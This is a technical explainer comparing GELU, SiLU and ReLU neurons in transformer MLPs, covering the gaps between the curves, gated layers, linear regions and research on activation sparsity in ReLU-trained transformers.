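# How closely GELU and SiLU neurons in transformers behave like ReLU neurons

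## ReLU, GELU and SiLU neurons, and what it means to behave alike

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An MLP often has several thousand neurons. Each neuron computes one number from its input and passes it through a fixed curve called the activation function. The original transformer used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most language models now use a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU. On a graph, both look much like ReLU, but they return small negative values where ReLU returns zero, and they bend where ReLU is straight.

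People who study the internals of these models have a reason to ignore the difference. A ReLU neuron is either off or linear, so a layer of them is piecewise linear, and linear algebra describes each piece completely. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that many analyses of single neurons focus mainly on large positive values and treat the negative side as inert, a habit left over from when ReLU was standard. Whether the habit is safe depends on what trained GELU and SiLU neurons do. It also depends on what "behaves like ReLU" means, because the phrase covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

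### What one neuron does

The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

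A single neuron works in three steps. It takes the dot product of the normalised residual stream x with its input weights w_in and adds a bias b, which gives the pre-activation z. It applies the activation function f. It then multiplies its output weights w_out, a vector as long as the residual stream, by the result:

z = w_in · x + b

contribution to the residual stream = f(z) w_out

The input weights fix which inputs drive the neuron, and the output weights fix its effect on everything downstream. For the whole layer, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write

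MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where the matrices collect the weights of all the neurons. Everything here is linear except f, so the whole question turns on the shape of one curve and on how trained weights exploit it.

### Three activation functions

The definitions are short:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

GELU(x) = x Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x

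SiLU(x) = x σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic sigmoid

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply their input x by a gate between 0 and 1. ReLU's gate is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU by making this gate random, so that it keeps the input with probability Φ(x) and sets it to zero otherwise, and then averaging over the two outcomes. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for game-playing agents. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found the same shape by automated search and named it Swish.

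Swish is the function x σ(βx), where β is an adjustable parameter. It equals SiLU when β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β approaches infinity. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU by x σ(1.702x), which places GELU between SiLU and ReLU.

At a pre-activation of −1, ReLU returns 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. At +1, the outputs are 1, 0.84 and 0.73. GELU and SiLU therefore differ from ReLU on both sides of zero. They are also not monotonic, because as the pre-activation falls below zero, the output first drops, to a minimum of about −0.28 for SiLU, and then rises back towards zero.

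### Plain and gated MLPs

The layer described so far is a plain MLP, with one projection going into the activation function and one coming out. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers with a second input projection that bypasses the activation function. The layer multiplies the two branches element by element. In the version with SiLU, SwiGLU, and without biases, the layer computes

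MLP(x) = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

with ⊙ for element-wise multiplication. GEGLU has GELU in the same place and ReGLU has ReLU. A gated layer needs three matrices where a plain one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. (Papers often write W_up for W_in and W_down for W_out. In a plain MLP the "up" projection feeds the activation function; in a gated one it is the branch that avoids it.)

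Gating changes what a negative output can do. A gated neuron contributes

SiLU(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

and the middle factor has no bound and can take either sign. Take a gate with a pre-activation of −1. A plain SiLU neuron at that point would add −0.27 times its output weights. If the linear branch happens to be −10, the gated neuron adds +2.7 times its output weights, which is neither small nor negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, built a tool for inspecting neurons around this fact: it sorts a neuron's activity by the four possible sign combinations of gate and linear branch. A gate is closed when its pre-activation is zero or negative. In ReGLU a closed gate adds exactly nothing, and in SwiGLU or GEGLU that guarantee is gone.

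The table shows which families use which layer. It draws on *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), and work by Kong and colleagues and by Gerstner and Schütze.

| MLP | Activation function | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | ReLU | the original transformer, OPT |
| Plain | GELU | GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon, MPT |
| Gated | SiLU (SwiGLU) | PaLM, Llama, Mistral, Qwen3, OLMo, DeepSeek-V2, Kimi K2 |
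| Gated | GELU (GEGLU) | Gemma |

Raschka's overview of open-weight models, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), describes SwiGLU as having replaced GELU. Elsewhere, Raschka calls the move from plain to gated layers a bigger change than the move from GELU to SiLU. That also seems true when comparing these neurons with ReLU neurons. Findings about GPT-2 or Pythia concern neurons whose negative outputs have a lower bound, so they need a separate check before being applied to Llama or Qwen.

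### Why ReLU gives linear regions and a smooth curve does not

Take a plain MLP with ReLU. For each neuron, the equation z = 0 defines a flat boundary through the input space, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. Now write a 1 for every neuron whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. This list is the input's on/off code. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the code along its diagonal. Since ReLU multiplies each pre-activation by its entry in the code,

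MLP(x) = W_out D (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

and as long as the code stays the same, D is constant. The layer is then a single affine map: a fixed matrix, W_out D W_in, times x, plus a fixed vector. The inputs that share a code form a convex polytope, because each neuron adds one linear inequality. A set of inputs on which the network applies one fixed affine map is a linear region. When an input crosses one boundary, one entry of the code flips and the matrix changes by one term, the product of that neuron's output and input weights.

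*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes these polytopes as basic units for explaining what a network has learned, and calls the on/off codes spline codes. Two neighbouring codes may happen to give the same affine map, so a region with one map can contain more than one code. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that there are always at least as many regions with one code as regions with one affine map, and that the two counts are generically very similar.

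With GELU in place of ReLU, the entries of D become Φ(z), fractions that change whenever the pre-activations do. Two inputs with the same on/off code now pass through different matrices. No stretch of the GELU curve is straight, even for positive z, so a neuron that is clearly on is only approximately linear, and the approximation is good only once z is fairly large. Black and colleagues point to a formal fix, a probabilistic code, under which the layer's map is a weighted average of the affine maps. This is exact for a single GELU neuron, because its output is the average of 0 and z with weights 1 − Φ(z) and Φ(z). But the weights depend on the input, so the layer no longer has the finite set of maps that made the method attractive.

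Even with ReLU, the exact result has two further limits. In a gated layer, an open gate multiplies one linear function of x by another, so a ReGLU layer is quadratic inside each region. Attention and normalisation are also not piecewise linear, so in a transformer the exact result holds for one plain MLP as a function of its normalised input, not for the whole model.

### Five claims under one phrase

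"GELU neurons behave like ReLU neurons" can mean any of the following:

- The curves are numerically close.
- Few neurons are active at once.
- Removing the negative outputs does no harm.
- A model trained with ReLU performs as well as one trained with GELU or SiLU.
- An on/off description predicts what the layer does.

The distance between the curves can be calculated without a trained model, so it doesn't show where a trained model's pre-activations fall. Ramachandran and colleagues trained an image classifier with SiLU and found that a large share of its pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, the range that contains the dip. They took this as a sign that the dip matters. This is weak evidence, because a neuron's pre-activations can fall in the dip without anything downstream depending on it, but the finding does rule out the idea that pre-activations stay in the tails, where the curves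 agree.

Even if each GELU neuron's output is close to that of a ReLU neuron, the small errors can add up across a layer. Suppose 3,000 GELU neurons all have a pre-activation of −1 and output weights of length 1, so that each contributes a vector of length 0.16. The sum of these vectors has a length of about 9 if they point in unrelated directions, and 476 if they all point the same way. By comparison, one strongly active neuron with a pre-activation of 5 contributes a vector of length 5. Which case a real layer resembles depends on its weights.

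Papers define sparsity differently. Gurnee and colleagues measure the fraction of a neuron's activations above zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues count exact zeros, and by that count Falcon 7B, a GELU model, is about 1% sparse. A GELU layer can therefore have nearly all its pre-activations below zero and almost no zeros among its outputs. Sparsity also doesn't determine whether a layer has linear regions. A GELU layer is affine nowhere, even with only 2% of its neurons above zero, while a plain ReLU layer is exactly affine in every region, even with half its neurons on.

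To remove the negative outputs of selected neurons in a trained model, Kong and colleagues clamp the pre-activation a to max(a, 0), then apply the usual smooth curve. Negative pre-activations then give zero, and positive ones give the same output as before. A ReLU swap replaces the curve itself, so it also changes the outputs for positive pre-activations. For a SiLU neuron with a pre-activation of +1, the clamp leaves the output at 0.73, while the swap raises it to 1.

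Replacing the activation with ReLU and clamping its negative outputs to zero are easy to confuse, but the replacement also changes the positive outputs. GELU and SiLU each fall short of ReLU by the same amount at +x as at −x. If the replacement damages a model, the change to the positive outputs may be responsible. If clamping does no damage, the neurons still differ from ReLU neurons because the positive half of the curve is still bent. Damage from clamping is also hard to interpret, because negative outputs that hardly vary from one input to the next act as a bias. Setting them to zero could hurt the model even though a constant could replace them without harm.

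A network trained with ReLU from the first step has weights adapted to ReLU, and it can reach the same loss as a GELU network while working differently inside. Equal performance can therefore show that language modelling does not need negative activation outputs, but not whether an existing GELU model depends on the ones it produces. Relufication, which swaps ReLU into a trained model and then trains it further, is an intermediate case. It starts from the original weights, but the further training can repair whatever the swap broke.

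Linear-region analysis relies on the claim about on/off descriptions, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the on/off codes carry information about the input. Black and colleagues, for instance, sorted text by such codes in GPT-2 small, a GELU model. The strong form is that the code and its affine map together reproduce the layer's output. For a plain MLP with the standard affine map, testing the strong form is the same as swapping in ReLU, because ReLU multiplies each pre-activation by its 0 or 1. Swapping one layer without retraining therefore measures how much the standard on/off description gets wrong there, while the clamp measures only the part of the error that comes from below zero. Even a bad result from the swap would not entirely rule out the strong form, because an affine map fitted to the layer's real outputs within a region might do better than the one ReLU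 supplies.

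## How far the curves are from ReLU, by calculation

Simple algebra gives the exact distance of GELU and SiLU from ReLU at any pre-activation. How much that distance matters depends on where a neuron's pre-activations fall, and therefore on the scale of its weights.

### One formula for both sides of zero

For negative x, ReLU returns 0, so the whole of GELU's output, xΦ(x), is the difference. For positive x, ReLU returns x, and the difference is xΦ(x) − x = −x(1 − Φ(x)). The normal distribution is symmetric, so 1 − Φ(x) equals Φ(−x), and one formula covers both cases:

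GELU(x) − ReLU(x) = −|x| Φ(−|x|)

The logistic sigmoid has the same symmetry, which gives

SiLU(x) − ReLU(x) = −|x| σ(−|x|)

GELU and SiLU lie below ReLU everywhere except at zero, and the gap is the same at x and −x. ReLU can be written as x/2 + |x|/2, and both smooth curves keep the x/2 but round off the corner in |x|/2.

| Distance from zero, \|x\| | GELU's gap to ReLU | SiLU's gap to ReLU |
|---|---|---|
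| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 (about the maximum) | 0.241 |
| 1.28 | 0.128 | 0.278 (about the maximum) |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.033 |

SiLU's maximum gap from ReLU is about 1.6 times GELU's, but the gaps differ far more in the tails. At a distance of 3 from zero, GELU almost equals ReLU, while SiLU still has half of its maximum gap. The total area between the curve and ReLU is π²/6, or about 1.64, for SiLU and exactly 0.5 for GELU. Knowing that pre-activations "mostly lie beyond 3" would therefore be nearly enough to conclude that GPT-2's GELU neurons mostly behave like ReLU neurons, but not enough to conclude the same about Llama's SiLU neurons.

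For positive x, the gap as a fraction of ReLU's output is Φ(−x) for GELU and σ(−x) for SiLU. GELU comes within 1% of ReLU when x is above about 2.3, and SiLU does so above about 4.6.

Since the gap is symmetric, the negative outputs account for exactly half of it, but the two halves may not matter equally to the model. Kong and colleagues tested the positive half alone. In a small share of each layer's neurons, they replaced SiLU with ReLU for positive pre-activations and kept SiLU's negative outputs, and perplexity hardly changed. They chose neurons with unusually non-normal pre-activations, and a random sample for comparison, so we can't infer from this what happens when every neuron in a layer changes at once.

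### Scale decides how much of the gap a neuron meets

A gap of 0.17 is large for a neuron whose pre-activations stay within ±0.5 and negligible for one that ranges over ±20. The family x σ(bx), introduced above as Swish, makes this precise, because

x σ(bx) = SiLU(bx) / b

Computing x·sigmoid(bx) is the same as multiplying the pre-activation by b, applying SiLU, and dividing the result by b. The maximum gap from ReLU is therefore 0.278/b, at a distance of 1.28/b from zero. With b = 1.7, which approximates GELU, the maximum gap is 0.164 at a distance of 0.75, close to GELU's true values. With b = 8, which Mirzadeh and colleagues included in their training runs, it is 0.035. At b = 0 the function is the straight line x/2. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU can similarly be moved towards ReLU by replacing the standard normal distribution with one that has a smaller standard deviation, though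 they fixed the standard deviation at 1.

Training can change the effective value of b in z·sigmoid(bz) without any change to the activation function. If a neuron's input weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its output weights are divided by 10, a ReLU neuron's output stays the same, since ReLU(10z)/10 = ReLU(z), but a SiLU neuron behaves as if b were 10. If the input weights and bias are shrunk instead, and the output weights enlarged to compensate, the SiLU neuron approaches a linear neuron with slope 1/2. One can therefore tell little about how ReLU-like a neuron is from its activation function without knowing the spread of its pre-activations.

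Model builders have to account for the scale of a neuron's input, as two cases show. Batch normalisation, which standardises a neuron's inputs over a batch of examples, has an optional scale parameter. Some software libraries switch it off by default, because with ReLU the next layer's weights can do the same job, but Ramachandran and colleagues warn that this default is wrong for Swish. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer built from vectors of length 1, where each pre-activation is a dot product of two unit vectors. For random vectors, the typical size of that product is 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions that is 0.025, where SiLU returns 0.0127, or nearly x/2, so the MLP would be close to linear in its gates. The model therefore multiplies the pre-activations by the square root of the dimension, which restores a standard deviation of about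 1.

When Ramachandran and colleagues let an image classifier learn its own values of b, the values ended up between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. This is only weak evidence that training doesn't push neurons towards the ReLU end, because the network could also make its neurons more like ReLU by enlarging their input weights.

### The average gap when pre-activations follow a normal distribution

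Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a study of how the size of signals changes from layer to layer, derives the mean output of GELU in this case:

mean of GELU = s² / √(2π(1 + s²))

The mean of ReLU is s/√(2π). Dividing one by the other leaves s/√(1 + s²), so the mean gap, as a share of ReLU's mean output, is

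1 − s/√(1 + s²)

SiLU has no formula this simple, but numerical integration gives the corresponding shares.

| Standard deviation s | Mean GELU gap, share of mean ReLU output | Mean SiLU gap, share of mean ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |

For large s, the GELU share falls roughly as 1/(2s²). From s = 1 to s = 3, it falls mostly because ReLU's output grows, since the mean GELU gap itself only shrinks from 0.117 to 0.061.

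When the mean is below zero, the gap between the average outputs of GELU and ReLU can be larger than ReLU's average output. With a mean of −1 and s = 1, ReLU averages 0.083 and GELU averages −0.020. With a mean of −3, the gap shrinks to about 0.02, but ReLU averages only 0.0004. If a neuron is rarely on, these averages barely reflect the few inputs where it is strongly active, and the two curves may agree very well on those inputs.

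### Where real pre-activations fall

A normal distribution is a reasonable starting point for modeling pre-activations. Gurnee and colleagues recorded pre-activations over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia, both GELU models, and found that most neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) near 3, the values for a normal distribution. These statistics describe only the distribution's shape, not its mean or spread, so two neurons with a kurtosis of 3 can still fall in the top and bottom rows of the table above.

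The exceptions in their data are the "universal" neurons, whose activity closely matches that of some neuron in models trained from other random seeds. They make up 1% to 5% of neurons, depending on the model. They tend to have large weights, a large negative bias and a strongly negative mean pre-activation, with occasional very positive values. Such a neuron might have a pre-activation of −3 on most tokens and +4 on a few, and GELU differs from ReLU by 0.004 at −3 and by 0.0001 at +4. Universal neurons also tend to have clear interpretations, so the neurons people are most likely to choose to study may well be the most ReLU-like in the model and unrepresentative of the rest.

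Scale also varies with depth. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) reports that in seven Pythia models, neurons in early layers stand out for combining large input weights with large negative biases. Large weights widen the distribution of pre-activations, and a negative bias shifts it left. Both affect the gap, so a single value of s for a whole model would be misleading.

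Kong and colleagues plot the pre-activations of individual neurons from the second MLP of two models. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, most pre-activations form a roughly normal hump that peaks below zero. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, most lie near zero, and the negative side has several distinct peaks. ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, so separate negative peaks would not affect a ReLU neuron's output. These neurons were again chosen for their unusual distributions, so the contrast may be weaker in others.

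Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU in Llama 7B and trained it further, after which 62% of the gates' outputs were zero. They report that moving the cutoff from 0 to 1 would drop 95% of the pre-activations. They also report that the distribution hardly changes during that training, so these numbers should roughly describe the original model too. About a third of all gate pre-activations then lie between 0 and 1, where SiLU returns only 50% to 73% of what ReLU would, and one in twenty lies above 1. A normal distribution with these two percentiles has a mean of about −0.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. For that distribution, ReLU averages 0.20 and SiLU 0.02, so the gap would be about nine tenths of ReLU's mean output. This figure is rough, because the real distribution pools many neurons and may not be normal, but it puts the typical Llama gate near the top of the table,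 well away from the region where SiLU and ReLU agree.

### How small gaps become large

In a plain MLP, small gaps add up if the output weights align, as in the earlier example with 3,000 neurons. The gaps all have the same sign, so only the output weights can make them cancel.

Much of an aligned sum may be harmless because it is nearly constant across inputs. For pre-activations with mean zero and s = 1, GELU's gap has a mean of 0.117 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. If 3,000 such neurons have output weights of length 1 that all point the same way, their gaps sum to about 350 on average. If the gaps also vary independently, the sum changes by only about 3 from one input to the next, so adding a constant to the layer's output bias would cancel nearly all of the error. The sum may vary more in practice, since neurons in one layer read the same residual stream and often rise and fall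 together. The example mainly shows that the size of an aligned sum can overstate how much information the gaps carry.

In a gated MLP, the linear branch multiplies the gap, and it does so on both sides of zero. With the gate at −1.28 and the linear branch at −4, a SwiGLU neuron's output is

−0.278 × −4 ≈ +1.11

where ReLU would give 0. With the gate at +1.28 and the same linear branch, SiLU gives −4.01 and ReLU gives −5.12, which is the same discrepancy. In general its size is |g| σ(−|g|) times that of the linear branch, for a gate pre-activation g.

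The sign of this error depends on the linear branch, which changes how errors combine. In Gemma 3 4B, a GEGLU model, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that a neuron's large activations come mostly from open gates, with the linear branch positive about as often as negative. If the signs are similarly mixed when gates are closed, the errors will partly cancel across neurons, making the ReLU approximation more accurate. But a fixed bias can no longer correct the remaining error, because that error changes sign with the input. A later section reports the measured sum over closed gates in trained models, to show how far the errors cancel in practice.

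In the same Gemma data, however, the largest activations occur where the gate's pre-activation is large and GELU is almost straight. Across sampled neurons, activations peak sharply at zero and have heavy tails in both directions. Neurons will therefore closely resemble ReGLU neurons in an analysis limited to the tails.

### Slopes

Two curves can be close in value and still respond differently to a small change in input. This matters for any method that uses gradients, and for linear regions in particular, because the slope of each neuron determines the layer's local linear map. ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it. For the smooth curves,

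GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + x φ(x)

SiLU′(x) = σ(x) + x σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At zero both slopes are exactly ½, so the slope is furthest from ReLU's at the very point where the values agree.

GELU's slope is negative for inputs below about −0.75 and reaches its minimum of −0.13 at −1.41. In this range, raising the pre-activation of a neuron that looks "off" lowers its output. SiLU's slope turns negative below −1.28 and reaches its minimum of −0.10 near −2.4. At −3, SiLU's slope is still −0.09, while GELU's is −0.01.

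The slopes of each curve at x and −x always add up to 1, so wherever the slope is negative at −x, it is above 1 at x. For a ReLU neuron, the slope equals the ratio of output to pre-activation, so one diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s gives both the layer's output and its gradient. At a pre-activation of +1, a GELU neuron's output is 0.84, or 16% below ReLU's, but its slope is 1.08, so its diagonal entry would have to be 0.84 for the output and 1.08 for the gradient.

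A gated neuron's output has a separate slope for each branch. When a ReGLU gate's pre-activation is negative, small changes to either branch have no effect. When a SwiGLU gate's pre-activation is −1.28, small changes to the gate also have almost no effect, because SiLU is flat at its minimum. Changes to the linear branch still reach the output, multiplied by −0.28, so the neuron acts as a weak linear neuron with its sign reversed.

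## Sparse activation in transformers trained with ReLU: the lazy neuron phenomenon

ReLU produces exact zeros, so researchers can measure a ReLU model's sparsity by counting them, without choosing a threshold. Using this count, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that training leaves only a few percent of neurons active on a given input in text and image transformers. Whether GELU neurons end up in a similar state depends on what drives the ReLU neurons' pre-activations below zero.

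### How few neurons are active

Li and colleagues worked mainly with T5, an encoder-decoder language model that learns to fill in missing spans of web text, and ViT (Vision Transformer), which classifies images. At the Base size, each MLP in both models has 3,072 neurons. For every token, they measured the percentage of neurons with an output above zero after ReLU.

This percentage started near 50%, because random weights produce positive and negative pre-activations about equally often. By the end of training, it had fallen to an average of 2.7% across the 24 layers of T5-Base, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. (The paper's abstract gives 3.0%.) In ViT-B/16, the Base-size ViT, it fell to 6.3%. BERT, an encoder language model, ended below 10% when trained with ReLU.

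In T5-Base, 2.7% is about 83 active neurons per token. Within a linear region, a plain ReLU layer applies the matrix W_out D W_in to its input, and the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the number of active neurons. With 83 active neurons, the layer therefore responds to at most 83 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions within that region.

Sparsity appeared in every layer, though the first few and last few layers were usually denser than those in the middle. The percentage of active neurons was almost the same on training and held-out text, and fine-tuning T5 to answer questions changed it little. Larger models were sparser. In a T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of neurons active, while the shallower versions stayed above 1% in all layers. Widening the MLPs also lowered the percentage but raised the number of neurons active on each token.

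The share of active neurons depends heavily on how the model was trained. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained ReLU models of the same types as baselines for their own methods. Their ViT-Base had 8.7% of its neurons active on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of 1.3 million images, compared with 5.7% for the ViT that Li and colleagues trained on the same images. Their T5-Base had 29.9% active, about ten times the earlier figure, although both groups trained for 100,000 steps on the same collection of web text. A figure like "3% of neurons" from one training run is therefore a poor guess for ReLU transformers in general.

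Models can also perform about as well with fewer active neurons than they use by default. Li and colleagues trained a ViT that keeps only the 128 largest outputs in each MLP and sets the rest to zero. This caps activity at about 4% of neurons, compared with an average of 5.7% in the ordinary model. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k was 74.83% with the cap and 74.85% without it. The weakest active neurons seem unnecessary, at least when the model is trained with the cap from the start.

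### Which neurons are active

An average of 3% could mean that the same few neurons are always on and the rest are dead, or that different neurons are on for different tokens. In the first case, nearly every token would have the same on/off code, and the layer would in practice be a single linear map.

Li and colleagues ran a pretrained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens and recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer was active. A few neurons were active on around half the tokens, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than 10%. No neuron was dead. The least active one was on for about 0.001% of tokens, roughly four in the sample, and 99% of neurons were active on more than 1%. The other layers looked similar, so the set of active neurons in this model varies from token to token.

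Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a less uniform pattern in a decoder-only model, the type used for most current language models. Their main model, trained to predict the next token, had six layers with 32,768 neurons in each MLP. They counted how many neurons were active on an average token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in an 8,192-token batch.

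| Layer | Active on an average token | Active somewhere in a sequence | Active somewhere in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers are about equally sparse on a single token, but across tokens the first layer uses a small, fixed group of neurons while the last uses nearly all of its neurons. Among neurons that are active at all in a sequence, the median neuron is active on 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and 0.6% in the last. Wild and Anderson suggest that late layers use a nearly binary code, with most of the information in which neurons are active, and that the first layer relies more on how strongly they are active. If they are right, recording only which neurons are active would lose more information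 in the first layer than in the last, even in a ReLU model.

These results also differ from the T5 check on dead neurons. In the decoder's first layer, 97% of neurons were active somewhere in the first training batch, but 84% of the layer's neurons later switched off. A batch has only 8,192 tokens, but a neuron active on 1% of tokens would almost certainly be active somewhere in it, and nearly all the T5 neurons were active at least that often. The difference must therefore come from the models or their training. The decoder's MLPs were more than ten times as wide as T5's, and lowering its peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of first-layer neurons in use from 13% to 37%.

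A masking test suggests that the silent neurons were of no use to the model. At step 50,000 of a million-step run, Wild and Anderson fixed at zero every neuron that was silent in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and continued training. They found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they instead fixed a random 30% at zero, performance collapsed.

Very few neurons in this model switched off in the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rate, and many switched off soon afterwards. This timing fits poorly with the usual explanation of neuron death, in which an unusual batch produces a large update that accidentally pushes a neuron's pre-activations below zero for good. Neurons that were silent early in training could also become active again, because the layers below kept changing their inputs.

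Work on other models also finds silent neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports dead neurons, mostly in early layers, and neurons that are active only at the first few positions in a text. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on activation size. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were silent throughout a training step of about a million tokens. That level partly reflects the penalty, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons are silent after ordinary training.

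### Random labels, random images and unlimited data

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity comes from the data by retraining ViT on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. They replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones, which should make the activations dense if meaningful labels cause the sparsity. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the first five layers became sparser still and the last seven became denser, but fewer than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer.

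Natural images have structure that a network could compress regardless of the labels. To remove that structure, one experiment replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but again fewer than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer.

A large model might still need few neurons because it has more than enough capacity to memorise its training set. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated new random images with new random labels throughout training, so that no pair repeated and there was nothing to memorise. The first four layers again became sparser. In the fifth to eighth layers, the share of active neurons rose to between about 10% and 20%, which is clearly denser than usual but far below the 50% of an untrained network.

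The data therefore affect the level of sparsity but aren't its main source, which suggests that the training process is. An experiment with two-layer networks supports this. When they were trained on an unlimited supply of random images and random labels in ten classes, their accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing, while the share of active neurons fell close to zero. A network can thus be extremely sparse without having learned anything, so sparsity alone doesn't show that neurons have become selective detectors of meaningful features.

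### The gradient at the start of training

Why would training turn neurons off regardless of the data? Li and colleagues give an argument about the first update. Take the last MLP of a network, and let its output f be the sum of the neurons' contributions:

f = Σ ReLU(z_j) w_j

where z_j is the pre-activation of neuron j and w_j its output weights. With a squared-error loss, ½‖f − y‖² for a target y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of an active neuron i is

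w_i · (f − y) = z_i ‖w_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(z_j) (w_j · w_i) − w_i · y

At initialisation, the output weights are random with mean zero and unrelated to each other and to the target. The sum over other neurons and the term with y are therefore zero on average. The remaining term, z_i ‖w_i‖², is positive for any active neuron. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so on average it lowers the pre-activation.

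The intuition is that an untrained neuron adds a vector in a random direction, which is more likely to increase the error than to reduce it. Until the neuron has learned something useful, the easiest way to reduce the error is to shrink its contribution.

The same conclusion holds for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Its derivative is w_i · (q − y), where q is the vector of predicted probabilities. An active neuron raises the outputs for which its weights are positive, so q gives those outputs slightly more probability. This makes w_i · q positive on average, and since w_i · y averages zero, the derivative is also positive on average.

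This argument covers only the last MLP and only the first update, because after that the output weights are no longer independent of the targets. The push also shrinks as the pre-activation approaches zero, so it can't by itself drive the pre-activation far below zero. But because the neuron uses the same weights and bias for every input, an update that lowers its pre-activation on inputs where it is active can also lower it on others, through the bias or any component the inputs share. Li and colleagues add that, in practice, the percentage keeps falling well beyond the first step before it levels off.

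### Noise and flat minima

Later theories are meant to cover the rest of training. Most start from the observation that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch of data, tends to settle in flat minima. These are weight settings where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) attributes sparsity to the noise in SGD. When the steps are large, the loss stops falling for a while and the noise stays strong. The paper argues that this noise tends to reduce the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The input weights of a ReLU neuron have a non-zero gradient only on examples where the neuron is active, so the noise favours neurons that are active on few examples. In an image classifier, the share of distinct, non-zero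 activations near the output was typically 50% to 60% after training with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. Theory supports this effect for a very simple class of linear networks, but it remains a conjecture for networks in general. It fits Li and colleagues' finding that larger learning rates made two-layer networks sparser.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) studied a training method designed to find flat minima. For a two-layer ReLU network, they show that every update contains a component that lowers each positive pre-activation in proportion to its size. In a network with 100 neurons, the strongest setting left only ten active on any training example. The weights did not shrink, so the method was turning neurons off by moving their pre-activations below zero. Standard training doesn't use this method, so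 the result only suggests what a preference for flatness could do.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, extended the idea to deep networks under standard training. They argue that, in a flat minimum, small disturbances to the hidden activations must also have little effect on the loss. One way to reduce this effect is to turn neurons off, because a ReLU neuron that is well below zero doesn't respond to a small disturbance. Much of the paper is about ruling out other ways, such as smaller weights.

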